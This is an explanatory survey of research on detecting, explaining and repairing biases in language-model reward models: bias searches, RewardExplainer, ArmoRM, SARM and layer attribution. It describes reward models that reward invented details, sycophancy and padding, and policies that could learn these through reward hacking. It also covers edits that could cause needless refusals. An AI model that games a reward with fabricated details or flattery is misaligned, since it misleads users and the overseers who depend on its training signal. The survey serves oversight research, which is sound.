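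The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or medical advice, because a reward model's preferences can depend on the topic. On a broad mixture of prompts, for example, adding a list changed Skywork-V2-8B's score by only 0.02 on average. On requests for how-to guides, it raised the score by 2.30. For each topic, the search has four steps:

1. *Propose.* Six open language models answer the topic's prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads the scored answers and suggests attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. The researchers don't tell it that they are looking for biases, because it might then repeat biases it had read about in training.
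2. *Test.* A rewriter adds each attribute to a sample of answers, and the reward model and the judge compare the results with the versions that lack it.
3. *Select.* The search keeps the attributes closest to the Pareto frontier, which consists of those that no other attribute beats on both measures at once.
4. *Mutate.* A language model writes four variations of each surviving attribute, and the search returns to the second step.

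After five rounds, up to ten candidates remained for each topic. Wang and colleagues tested these on new prompts with rewriters from three companies. From those that passed, they removed near-duplicates and kept only the candidates they considered undesirable to people. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. They tested these 17 again on prompts not used in the search.

Repeated rounds seem to help. With the same total of 320 candidates per topic, five rounds worked better than three, and three worked better than one. But Wang and colleagues could run each version only once, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

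### Triple spaces between words

The strangest bias appeared in answers to questions about politicians and political events. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, and the search developed this into a series of typographical attributes:

| Generation | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
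| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

Both evaluators penalized the first two attributes, so these were not biases. The attributes presumably survived selection because it considers both measures and the judge's verdict was so one-sided. Without them, the search might never have reached triple spaces, which appeared in none of the sampled answers and so could not have come directly from the first step.

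On the final test prompts, triple spacing raised the reward model's score by 1.00 to 1.27, depending on the rewriter, but the judge preferred the triple-spaced version in only 2% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 1.2 corresponds to a predicted 77% chance that a person would prefer the triple-spaced version.

Wang and colleagues then tested triple spacing on all 20 topics. It raised the average score on 13 of them, by as much as 2.37 for people seeking agreement with a conspiracy theory, though two of those effects were too small to distinguish from zero. It lowered the score on the other seven topics, including by 2.20 for Python debugging and 3.68 for workplace emails. The average over all 20 topics is only about +0.07, so a search on mixed prompts would probably have missed this bias. An overseer who found the bias on one topic and penalised triple spacing everywhere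 would also be correcting a fault that doesn't exist on many of the other topics.

This is a clear fault in the reward model, but it may never affect a policy. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a policy sometimes writes, and ordinary language models almost never put three spaces between words. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, a policy may not learn some of the biases they found.

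### Invented details

A policy is much more likely to learn another of the biases. The search found that, for questions about plausible events that never happened, the reward model favoured answers with a short, unsourced quotation from a named official or agency. In one example, a user asked whether a newspaper had corrected a story. The original answer said only that the assistant could not provide information about specific articles, and the rewrite added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief. Adding such quotations raised the score by 1.10 to 1.29, and the judge preferred the answers containing them in 8% to 18% of pairs.

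Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was one case of a broader pattern. They wrote a new attribute themselves, asking for specific, subtly false details about the made-up event, and tested it the same way. The average reward rose by 2.52, while the judge's win rate was 0.156. Under the reward model, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to a 93% chance that a person would prefer the answer with the invented details.

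Language models already invent details, so training a policy on these scores would have many chances to reinforce the habit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this preference may be one reason models become more convincing when trained on human feedback. An overseer should read the edited pairs as well as the descriptions, because a rule based on the literal wording of the original description would have covered quotations but missed other kinds of invention.

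### How far to trust the edits

Of the 17 final candidates, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. To count as significant, an effect had to hold for at least two of the three rewriters. This was a sensible precaution, because effects sometimes varied widely between rewriters. For TikTok ideas, replacing short, punchy lines with long paragraphs raised the score by 6.37 with GPT-5-mini as the rewriter, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two. An overseer who used only GPT-5-mini would have reported a very strong bias that may not exist.

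GPT-5-mini was also the only rewriter used during the search itself, which saved money but probably skewed the results. Among hundreds of candidates, some will score well because of a side effect of one rewriter's edits, and the search will tend to keep them. GPT-5-mini produced the largest reward difference for 12 of the 17 candidates, when about six would be typical if the rewriters were interchangeable. GPT-5-mini may just make stronger edits, but the pattern is a good reason to confirm every result with a rewriter not used in the search.

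Wang and colleagues' definition requires two rewrites, one with the attribute and one without it, but they compared a single rewrite with the original answer because most originals already lacked the attribute. Reber and colleagues warn about this kind of comparison. Wang and colleagues told the rewriters not to correct mistakes, and a language model that checked the pairs rated the vast majority as nearly perfect minimal edits. This reduces the concern that rewriters accidentally tidied the answers, but doesn't rule it out.

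Some edits also have side effects that no rewriter could avoid. In the conspiracy topic, many original answers were bare refusals such as "I can't help with that." Adding a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress raised the score by 2.46 to 3.20. The reward model may give higher scores to this particular advice, or it may score any second sentence above a bare refusal. All three rewriters had to lengthen the answer, so their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length would help to separate the two. Triple spaces are even simpler to check because a short program can insert them without changing anything else.

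### When the judge has the same bias

The search relies only on two automated evaluators, the reward model and the judge, until the manual check at the end. If both favour an attribute that people don't want, the search discards it because it doesn't meet the definition of a bias.

AI judges have biases of this kind. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to make pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per attribute, and reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. With a judge like that, $J(A)$ for sycophancy would be around 0.8, and the search would discard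 sycophancy however strongly the reward model favoured it.

Wang and colleagues reply that the choice of judge should not matter much, as long as the judge is capable and aligned enough. They print a random sample of 15 edited pairs so that readers can see that the edits make the answers worse. There is also some evidence that their judge can recognise sycophancy. One of the ten confirmed biases was telling believers in conspiracy theories that their vigilance shows responsible scepticism, and the judge preferred this in only 9% to 36% of pairs. But their reply assumes that the judge is aligned enough, which is much of what an overseer needs to find out.

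In the manual check, a person reading the final list can remove harmless attributes that the judge objected to, but can't catch harmful ones that it approved of, because those never reach the list. Some verdicts on the list are also debatable. For example, a worried user might appreciate the suggestion to see a professional.

The method can also miss a bias when the judge is neutral. In the Python topic, ending an answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 with all three rewriters, but the judge's win rate was exactly 0.50, so the method does not count the phrase as a bias. The phrase is harmless in a single answer, but a policy trained on this reward model could easily learn to end every coding answer with it, much as OpenAI's models learned to mention goblins.

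*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) avoids this problem by calling any systematic shift a bias and leaving people to decide whether it is wrong. It applies a similar search to language models' decisions, looking for influences that their written reasoning omits. An overseer of a reward model could likewise have people review the attributes the model favours most, including those the judge approved or rated neutral. This need not be expensive. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid participants a dollar per submission for most of their studies. At that rate, three judgments on each of 100 pairs would cost roughly $300 per attribute.

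### Training an explainer on the results of edits

A search like this describes a reward model's general tendencies on a topic. To explain individual verdicts, He and colleagues trained RewardExplainer on the results of edits.

The training has two stages. First, the explainer learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs of answers. These explanations sound reasonable, but this stage doesn't reward the explainer for describing the reward model accurately. In the second stage, the explainer proposes several reasons for each of about 4,000 pairs, and another language model edits the answers to add or remove the behaviour each reason describes. If adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers it, the reason goes into the preferred set. An equal number of reasons that failed at least one of these tests go into the rejected set. DPO then trains the explainer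 to produce reasons more like the preferred ones. After training, it can explain a new pair without any edits.

For a reward model called FsfairX, with an explainer built on the small open model Qwen3-4B, the second stage raised the share of reasons that passed both editing tests from 32.3% to 48.4%. It also raised the share that correctly predicted which answer the reward model preferred, from 73.6% to 91.6%. Even after training, many reasons that predicted the preferred answer still failed at least one editing test.

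The two tests are not very demanding, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of reasons would pass both. When GPT-4o chose reasons from Jiang and colleagues' 15 preset attributes, they passed 19% to 23% of the time, no better than chance. The trained explainer clearly does better than chance, but some of its reasons probably also pass by luck.

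On the other hand, testing in both directions gives some protection against leaky edits. Suppose a behaviour adds $e$ to an answer's score, and rewriting changes the score by a further $t$ whichever way the edit goes, perhaps because the rewriter tidies the text. The two changes in score are

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = e + t, \qquad \Delta_{\text{remove}} = -e + t$$

The first is positive and the second negative only if $e$ is larger than $|t|$, so a behaviour with no effect of its own can't pass both tests just because the rewriter tidied both answers. This no longer holds if the side effect changes direction along with the edit.

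One of He and colleagues' examples shows the difficulty. The question was "Why can cattle fly?", and the proposed reason the better answer scored higher was that it responded directly before giving context. The lower-scoring answer contained a muddled sentence that seemed to say that cattle have wings. Adding a statement at the start that cattle cannot fly raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. But the statement also made the answer clearer, so the gain may have little to do with directness. The edit to the higher-scoring answer is better evidence because it left the content almost unchanged. It moved the same statement to after the explanation, and the score fell from 7.06 to 5.75. The effect of putting the answer first is therefore probably closer to 1.3 points than 2.7.

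### Repairing the reward model

He and colleagues also used the explainer to find biases worth correcting. They took 50 preference pairs for each reward model and kept a reason only if it passed both tests and the reward model had given the higher score to the answer people rejected. They therefore used human choices where Wang and colleagues used an AI judge, though on a small scale. If a reward model's scores matched people's choices on three quarters of the pairs, only about 12 pairs would remain as evidence.

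For one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, GPT-5.5 grouped the remaining reasons into six biases:

- padding an answer with extra words
- polished, technical-sounding language
- restating the user's own context
- broadening the answer beyond the question
- more assertive wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

To correct biases like these, He and colleagues had GPT-4o add them to answers that people had rejected. A second call to GPT-4o checked that the preferred answer was still better and did not show the bias. This produced between 528 and 811 new pairs for each reward model. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs and trained the reward model further. As a control, they trained another copy on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

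| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork (1.7B) | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork (1.7B) | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

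The control, which used only ordinary pairs, achieved 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, so most of that improvement did not depend on knowing the biases. The targeted pairs mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, at least for the first two models, for which ordinary pairs alone achieved at most a third of the improvement. Skywork, which started out strongest, barely changed on either benchmark, and its score on the sycophancy part of RewardHackBench fell from 79.5 to 77.1. General ability, measured on a third benchmark, stayed within two points of the original for all three models.

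Bharadwaj and colleagues had earlier tried nearly the same repair and checked the results against people's judgments. After training, the reward models disagreed with people on an average of 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon, but disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original reward models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and the new training data pushed them further in that direction. Whether this is a fault depends on what the overseer wants. After the GPT-4o update, an overseer might well prefer a reward model that chooses sycophantic answers less often than the raters do.

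The data from He and colleagues could also lead to overcorrection, because the targeted attribute always appears in the losing answer. This is reasonable for padding, but a reward model trained on such pairs might learn to penalise honest statements of uncertainty as well as those made only for show. A sensible safeguard would be to add pairs in which the better answer states its uncertainty and the worse one does not.

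These biases also seem hard to remove for good. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in five high-quality reward models despite earlier work on these problems.

Neither He and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues trained a policy with a repaired reward model, so it is unclear whether the repairs would make a chatbot less wordy or less sycophantic. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report some encouraging evidence in *BiasReducer*. They edited a reward model's internal weights instead of retraining it, and found that policies trained with the edited model were less wordy and less sycophantic, at similar quality. He and colleagues could run a similar test by training a policy on each of their existing reward models (original, control and repaired), then counting how often each policy shows the six habits.

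## Reward models built from named parts

Some researchers have built reward models whose score is a sum of named parts, so that an overseer can see how much each part contributed and change its weight. They were trying to avoid having to work out a model's habits from the outside before repairing it, as He and colleagues had to. ArmoRM (2024) adds up ratings for qualities such as honesty, and SARM (2025) adds up features from a sparse autoencoder.

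### Nineteen scores

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) motivates ArmoRM with a hypothetical case in which 40% of an answer's score comes from its helpfulness and 60% from its length. An overseer who could see these percentages would recognise a bias towards length and, with the right controls, could make the score depend on helpfulness alone.

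ArmoRM's parts learn from absolute ratings because preference pairs lose information. A pair of answers rated 5 and 1 gets the same label as a pair rated 3 and 2. The developers combined eight datasets that together rate 19 qualities, and converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They then took FsfairX, an ordinary reward model, and added a layer that predicts each of the 19 ratings as a weighted sum of FsfairX's internal numbers. They kept FsfairX itself frozen, so all the part scores are computed from the same internal representation.

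The names of the parts can mislead an overseer who doesn't know who gave the ratings. ArmoRM, for example, learned its scores from several datasets. In one, 200 annotators in the United States rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In another, GPT-4 rated qualities including honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Five more scores, such as code complexity and code style, come from a dataset of programming answers. ArmoRM has two scores called helpfulness, which its developers kept separate because the raters followed different instructions. Its honesty score predicts GPT-4's rating, which may differ from a person's.

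### Different weights for different prompts

To get a single score, ArmoRM weights the parts according to the prompt. A small gating network reads the prompt, but not the answer, and produces 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The total is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}\big)$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the weight of part $i$ for prompt $x$, $r_i$ is the part's score, and the subtracted term is a correction for length. Nobody sets the weights by hand. The gating network learns them from ten datasets of preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

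Here is an invented example with three parts and no length correction. For a maths question, the weights are 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.4 for truthfulness and 0.1 for safety. For a question about dangerous chemicals, they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Suppose a detailed answer and a cautious answer to each question happen to get the same part scores both times:

| | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Safety | Total, maths | Total, chemicals |
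|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Cautious answer | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

The detailed answer wins on the maths question and loses on the other. Fixed weights would have to favour the same answer both times.

The developers added the length correction because most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity. They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity across one large dataset. This removes the bias on average, but a score could still be biased for particular kinds of prompt. For example, it might rise with length when the prompt asks for a definition and fall with length when the prompt asks for an essay, and the two effects would cancel out in the overall correlation.

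The model card for ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model) includes an example of what an overseer sees when a prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful". After the length correction, code complexity has the largest weight, at 0.199, followed by verbosity at −0.109 and instruction following at 0.079.

Neither the prompt nor the answer contains any code. The gating network may have learned that this part helps to predict people's choices on such prompts, whatever it measures there. But an overseer would learn little from the names about why one list of synonyms scored higher than another.

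### A good total with the wrong labels

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, compared with 83.6 for FsfairX and 89.3 for a reward model with more than 40 times as many parameters. Its largest gains over FsfairX were on difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8%, and on reasoning, where it rose from 86.4% to 97.3%. These results are good evidence that ArmoRM's total score works, but the benchmark doesn't test the separate parts.

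If someone swapped the names "honesty" and "code style" in ArmoRM's documentation, every total and the benchmark score would stay the same, so testing the totals provides no evidence that the names are right. A mix-up like this could easily happen, because ArmoRM returns 19 unnamed numbers that the overseer has to match to a list in the model card. An audit that used the wrong list would attribute its findings to the wrong qualities.

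The gating network can also compensate for a part that doesn't measure what its name suggests. For example, a safety part might respond mainly to apologies. Good answers to requests for weapons are often apologetic refusals, so the part would make the total score more accurate on those prompts, and the gating network would learn to rely on it. But it would also give a high safety score to an apologetic refusal when a parent asks about a child's medicine.

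To test a label, an overseer needs ratings of the named quality for answers that ArmoRM was not trained on. The most useful pairs of answers have very different ratings on that quality and similar ratings on the others. If one answer is much wordier but otherwise similar, the verbosity part should score it higher, and do so more reliably than the other 18 parts. This comparison matters because all the parts use the same internal representation. If the complexity part scores the wordier answer higher just as reliably, the overseer can't treat verbosity and complexity as separate controls.

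Ordinary preference pairs, such as those in HH-RLHF, are a poor test of whether a part of a reward model measures what its label describes. If the raters preferred simple answers, a part that measured complexity perfectly would disagree with most of their choices, even though its label was right.

The model card compares part scores with human ratings for only one answer, the list of synonyms. On a scale from 0 to 4, people rated it 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 2 for verbosity. ArmoRM predicted about 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3, which is fairly close, but an overseer would want hundreds of such comparisons, including some for the safety part. Even then, comparing scores with ratings can only show what a part score predicts. Finding out what produces the score requires looking inside the model. *reward-lens* (2026) offers a software library for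 this, tested on ArmoRM.

### Features instead of ratings

Zhang and colleagues object to designs like ArmoRM because collecting separate ratings for every quality is expensive, and because the score for each part is unexplained. Their own design, the Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model (SARM), needs only ordinary preference pairs and is built in two stages.

In the first stage, they train a sparse autoencoder on the internal numbers from halfway through a Llama 3 model's layers as it reads 50 million passages of web text. They use only the numbers at the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark. By then the model has read the whole sentence, so the features are more likely to represent what the sentence is about than which words it contains. A version trained on every token did slightly worse as a reward model.

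In the second stage, they discard all the layers after the midpoint and put the autoencoder's encoder in their place. They freeze the encoder and give each feature a single weight. Then they train these weights, along with the remaining layers of the language model, on about 80,000 preference pairs. The reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, w_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the last token of the question and answer, and $w_i$ is its weight. Most features are inactive, so most terms are zero. Unlike ArmoRM's weights, SARM's are the same for every prompt.

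The score is calculated directly from the features, so a list of the active features and their weights is a complete and faithful account of the final calculation. The list can be long, with up to 192 active features per answer in the largest version of SARM, but it could probably be much shorter. In a smaller version, reducing the active features from 144 to 48 lowered the score on *RewardBench 2* only from 62.5 to 62.0.

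Zhang and colleagues describe features including "calculations and programming" (with a weight of +0.00080), "ethical considerations" (+0.00071) and "harmful actions and advice" (−0.00088). As with reward signals, a weight affects a ranking only if the answers differ on that feature, so the positive weight on calculations matters little for maths questions, where every answer includes calculations. It could matter more if only one of two answers to a general question included an unrequested calculation.

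The largest SARM scored 73.6 on *RewardBench 2*. ArmoRM scored 66.5, and a conventional reward model by Skywork, the developer of SARM's preference data, scored 71.8 with nearly twice as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues call SARM the best model in their comparison, but it leaves out the version of Skywork-Reward-V2 that scored 84.1. Their result still suggests that a reward model can have this readable form and be as accurate as conventional models of similar size and training.

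### Changing one weight

Suppose an overseer finds that a small SARM scores instructions for credit card theft too highly. It has three features, with weights of +0.7 for ethical considerations, +0.8 for technical detail and −0.9 for harmful advice. The overseer doubles the last weight to −1.8. A user has asked how thieves steal card details, and there are three possible answers:

| Answer | Ethical | Technical | Harmful | Score before | Score after |
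|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and suggests calling the bank | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Gives working instructions for theft | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.85 | 0.95 |
| Explains common scams and how to avoid them | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.98 | 1.26 |

Before the change, the instructions for theft scored higher than the refusal. Now they score lower, as the overseer intended. But the explanation of common scams, which was the best answer and had the highest score, now also scores lower than the refusal. The feature is active on that answer because it describes theft, even though it does so to prevent theft.

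Changing a weight by $\Delta$ changes each answer's score by exactly $z_i\Delta$. If the feature is inactive, as with the refusal, the score doesn't change. As Zhang and colleagues say, this makes the effect of an edit precise and easy to calculate. But an edit can still have side effects, because the feature may also be active on answers the overseer didn't have in mind. Even answers whose scores stay the same can move in the ranking, as the refusal did.

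### The safety-feature experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested an edit of this kind on a single feature. They used safety questions from another benchmark, RM-Bench, to find the feature whose activation was most closely associated with the safer answers. They then multiplied that feature's weight by a constant and rescored the answers in *RewardBench 2*.

To see what changed, Zhang and colleagues divided these answers into two sets. The target set contained the preferred answers to safety questions, and the other set contained everything else, including the rejected answers to the same questions. Scores in the target set clearly shifted upwards, while the distribution of scores in the other set stayed almost the same. They graph both distributions but don't report the constant or the size of the shift as numbers. The size would mean little without the constant, since a larger constant produces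 a larger shift.

Multiplying a positive weight by a constant above 1 always raises the score of any answer on which the feature is active. The upward shift therefore shows only that a feature chosen for being active on safe answers in one benchmark is also active on safe answers in another. This is useful because the feature might have depended on quirks of the first benchmark, but it doesn't show what the feature represents.

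The lack of movement in the other set is better evidence that the edit was targeted. That set includes the rejected answers to safety questions, so the edit seems to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones rather than just respond to dangerous topics. But the set also contains answers about maths, facts and many other subjects, and a change that affected only a few of them would be hard to see. If the feature were active on 100 out of 5,000 answers, the overall distribution would barely move, even if all 100 were needless refusals.

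An overseer would want to know how many rankings the edit changed, and in which direction, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the reward model's accuracy after the edit, on safety or anything else. The model already got 91.3% of the safety questions right before the edit, so its accuracy there could rise by at most 8.7 points, while its accuracy on other questions could fall by more. A sensible check would be to have the model score a helpful answer and a refusal for harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

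### Whether the names are right

An overseer can edit a weight safely only if the feature has one meaning and the overseer knows what it is. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions of SARM's features and rated how consistent the examples behind each one were. Zhang and colleagues don't report checking the descriptions against new examples, as Movva and colleagues did with theirs, and they acknowledge that some features may have unclear meanings.

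Their published examples raise some doubts. One of the three examples for "ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," a stock closing line with no obvious ethical content. The feature may have been responding to an ethical point earlier in the answer that the short example leaves out. If it responds to the closing line itself, an overseer who raised the feature's weight to encourage ethical answers would be rewarding polite endings.

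Another sentence, about making a program easier to maintain, appears as an example for two features, which GPT-4o labeled "calculations and programming" and "general advice". This isn't necessarily a mistake, because several features can be active on the same sentence. But it means an overseer who lowered the weight on "general advice" could also lower the scores of answers about programming.

SARM's training is a further reason for caution. The autoencoder learned its features from the original language model, and the layers below it then continued to change while the encoder stayed frozen. Those layers can learn to activate a feature whenever doing so improves the prediction of people's choices, even if this does not fit the feature's original meaning. The descriptions come from the finished model, so they partly account for such changes. But the autoencoder's training was supposed to give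 each feature a single meaning, and nothing in the second stage preserves that.

As with ArmoRM, a high benchmark score can't settle the question for SARM. When Zhang and colleagues replaced SARM's trained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the reward model still scored 68.4. That is 5.2 points below the full SARM, so the trained features do help, but still above ArmoRM and GPT-4o.

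*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found an even smaller difference with a related design. Its reward model measures how strongly an answer's internal representation points in the direction of each of 256 selected features. The model was right on 94.4% of pairs from a safety dataset with those directions, and on 93.0% with random directions. Most of the accuracy evidently doesn't depend on the directions having a meaning a person could name.

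The editing tests that He and colleagues used for explanations would also work well for checking feature names. To test the feature named "ethical considerations", an overseer could add an ethical point to some answers and a polite closing line to others, then see which edit activates it. SARM makes this easier than usual because the overseer can observe the feature directly instead of inferring its effect from the total score. For a feature with a large weight, this test seems well worth running before changing anything.

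### No policy trained on the edit

Zhang and colleagues showed that changing a feature's weight can change the scores of existing answers, but they did not train a policy with SARM. A policy trained on the new scores would write new answers. If the overseer raised the weight of a feature that responds partly to closing lines, the policy might learn to add closing lines. SARM could be especially vulnerable to this because it reads its features at the last token of the answer, where the final sentence may have a large influence.

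The related experiments leave the same gap. Liu, Li and colleagues trained policies on preference pairs filtered by SparseRM, but they never edited its weights. Their results are still a reason not to rely on a reward model's accuracy. A version that used the full internal representation instead of selected features was slightly more accurate on the safety dataset, at 94.7%, but led to a slightly worse policy. The policy trained with SparseRM gave the safer answer the higher probability in 79.9% of test pairs, compared with 78.7% for the other policy.

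*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) comes closer to a test of reweighting. It describes policies trained on preferences from selected parts of ArmoRM, such as honesty and safety, instead of its usual total score. But the experiment also used ArmoRM's part scores to evaluate the policies. If the honesty part measured something other than honesty, a policy trained on it would learn that other thing and still get a good honesty score.

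As with an edited rubric, a proper test would compare a policy trained with the original SARM to one trained with the edited version, with people judging the answers. Some prompts should be unrelated to the edit, since changing a feature's weight could have side effects like those Gaebler and colleagues found when they raised the weight on helpfulness.

Developers also can't apply SARM to a reward model they already use without retraining it. *SteerRM* (2026) gives this as a reason to use sparse autoencoders on existing reward models instead. Fein and colleagues have also proposed a way to edit a finished reward model.

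## Inspecting the inside of a finished reward model

Few reward models have named parts like those of SARM, the design by Zhang and colleagues whose feature weights an overseer can edit. But an ordinary reward model computes its score in a simple last step, which researchers have used to trace a finished model's preferences back through its layers and, in some cases, to remove a preference without retraining.

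### Splitting a score by layer

A typical reward model is a language model with a different ending. Where a language model would choose the next word, the reward model takes its internal list of numbers at the answer's last token and multiplies it by a fixed list of weights. *reward-lens* writes the score as

$$r = w_r^{\top} h_{\text{final}} + b_r$$

where $h_{\text{final}}$ is the internal list, $w_r$ is the weight vector and $b_r$ is a constant. Each layer of the network adds to the list and leaves what is already there in place. It makes two additions, one from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The final list is therefore a sum, and so is the score:

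$$r = b_r + w_r^{\top} h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(w_r^{\top} a_k + w_r^{\top} m_k\big)$$

Here $h_0$ is the list before the first of the $L$ layers, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention and MLP blocks of layer $k$ add to it. If a block adds 5 points to the preferred answer's score and 1 point to the rejected answer's, it contributes 4 points to the gap between the two scores. Calculating these contributions is called attribution.

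The split is partly approximate. The model rescales its internal list just before the last multiplication, so the sum is exact only if the rescaling counts as part of $w_r$. ArmoRM has 19 weight vectors and mixes them differently for each prompt, so *reward-lens* simplifies further by using their plain average for most purposes.

The paper applied these tools to ArmoRM and an older Skywork reward model, using about 695 preference pairs for each. In both models, the last MLP block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs, whether the pairs concerned helpfulness, safety or correctness. Multiplying the unfinished list by $w_r$ after each layer also shows how much of the preference has formed by that point. The Skywork model typically didn't reach half of the final gap until about 90% of the way through its layers. ArmoRM reached half earlier, at 64% to 78%, and varied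 much more from pair to pair.

### Swapping a block and measuring again

Attribution shows only what each block added to the score, and later blocks respond to earlier ones, so it can't establish that the last few layers are the place to repair a bias. To find out what depends on a block, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on the preferred answer, replace one block's output with what the same block produced for the rejected answer, let the rest of the model run as usual, and measure the change in the score.

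The two methods can disagree. Suppose, for example, that a reward model gives 3 points for politeness. An early block detects politeness and records it in a form to which $w_r$ gives no weight. Block A adds 3 points when that record is present. Block B is a backup that adds 3 points only if the record is present and A has not added its points.

| | Detector's contribution | A's contribution | B's contribution | Points for politeness |
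|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite answer | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Polite answer, A swapped | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Polite answer, detector swapped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attribution assigns the entire preference to A, but disabling A would change nothing. Disabling the detector removes the preference, even though the detector contributes nothing to it directly.

*reward-lens* compared the two methods by ranking all 64 blocks in each model, once by the size of their contribution and once by the size of their patching effect. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was −0.256 for the Skywork model and −0.027 for ArmoRM, so a large contribution did not indicate a large effect. However, each average covers only three pairs of answers, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. Patching every block takes about 30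 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for attribution, which probably explains the small sample.

The details also raise doubts about the comparison. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP block contributed 5.60 points to the gap, more than any other block, but swapping it had almost no effect. The paper attributes such results to redundancy, but that can't explain this one, because no later block could make up for the loss of the last block.

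The cause may be that the two methods use different tokens. Attribution uses only the last token, while patching copies a block's output position by position until the shorter text ends. If the rejected answer is shorter, patching doesn't replace the output at the preferred answer's last token. In the last layer, a patch that misses the last token can't affect the score.

The early blocks seem to have the opposite problem. Swapping the first MLP block changed the score by 30.3 points, although the scores of the two answers in a helpfulness pair differed by only 6.4 points on average. If the swap had only passed on the rejected answer's weaknesses, the score should have changed by roughly that much. More likely, mixing the early processing of two different texts produced something unlike any real answer, and the model scored it erratically.

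The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence about reward models in general. The warning against treating a contribution as a cause is still sound, since any network of this kind can contain the arrangement in the example. An overseer would ideally patch every block before editing one, but on 200 pairs this would take about 100 hours on a single processor. Using attribution to shortlist blocks would be much faster, but it could miss a block like the detector.

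### Safety features as a guide to the data

A single block contributes to many judgments, so even a reliable patching result may reveal little about what the model rewards. Sparse autoencoder features are a finer unit. In an early experiment from 2024, a researcher removed individual features from a preference model (another name for a reward model) and measured how the score changed. Some features raised the score for stock phrases. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and removing the features responsible reversed only part of the increase.

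Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used features to find the training data that matters most for safety. They trained two small reward models, with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on 102,000 preference pairs from safety datasets. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's internal numbers and gave every feature a score:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

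Here $h_i^+$ is the feature's total activation over all preferred answers, $h_i^-$ is its total over the rejected ones, and $C$ keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. The researchers took the features with the largest positive or negative scores, had GPT-4o rate their relevance to safety, and kept the 32 with the top rating.

With these features they could rank the preference pairs. A pair ranks high if its preferred answer has much more activation per token than its rejected answer on the features with positive scores, and less on those with negative scores. To test the ranking, they reversed the labels of the highest-ranked pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data. These are the RewardBench results for the smaller model:

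| Labels reversed | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
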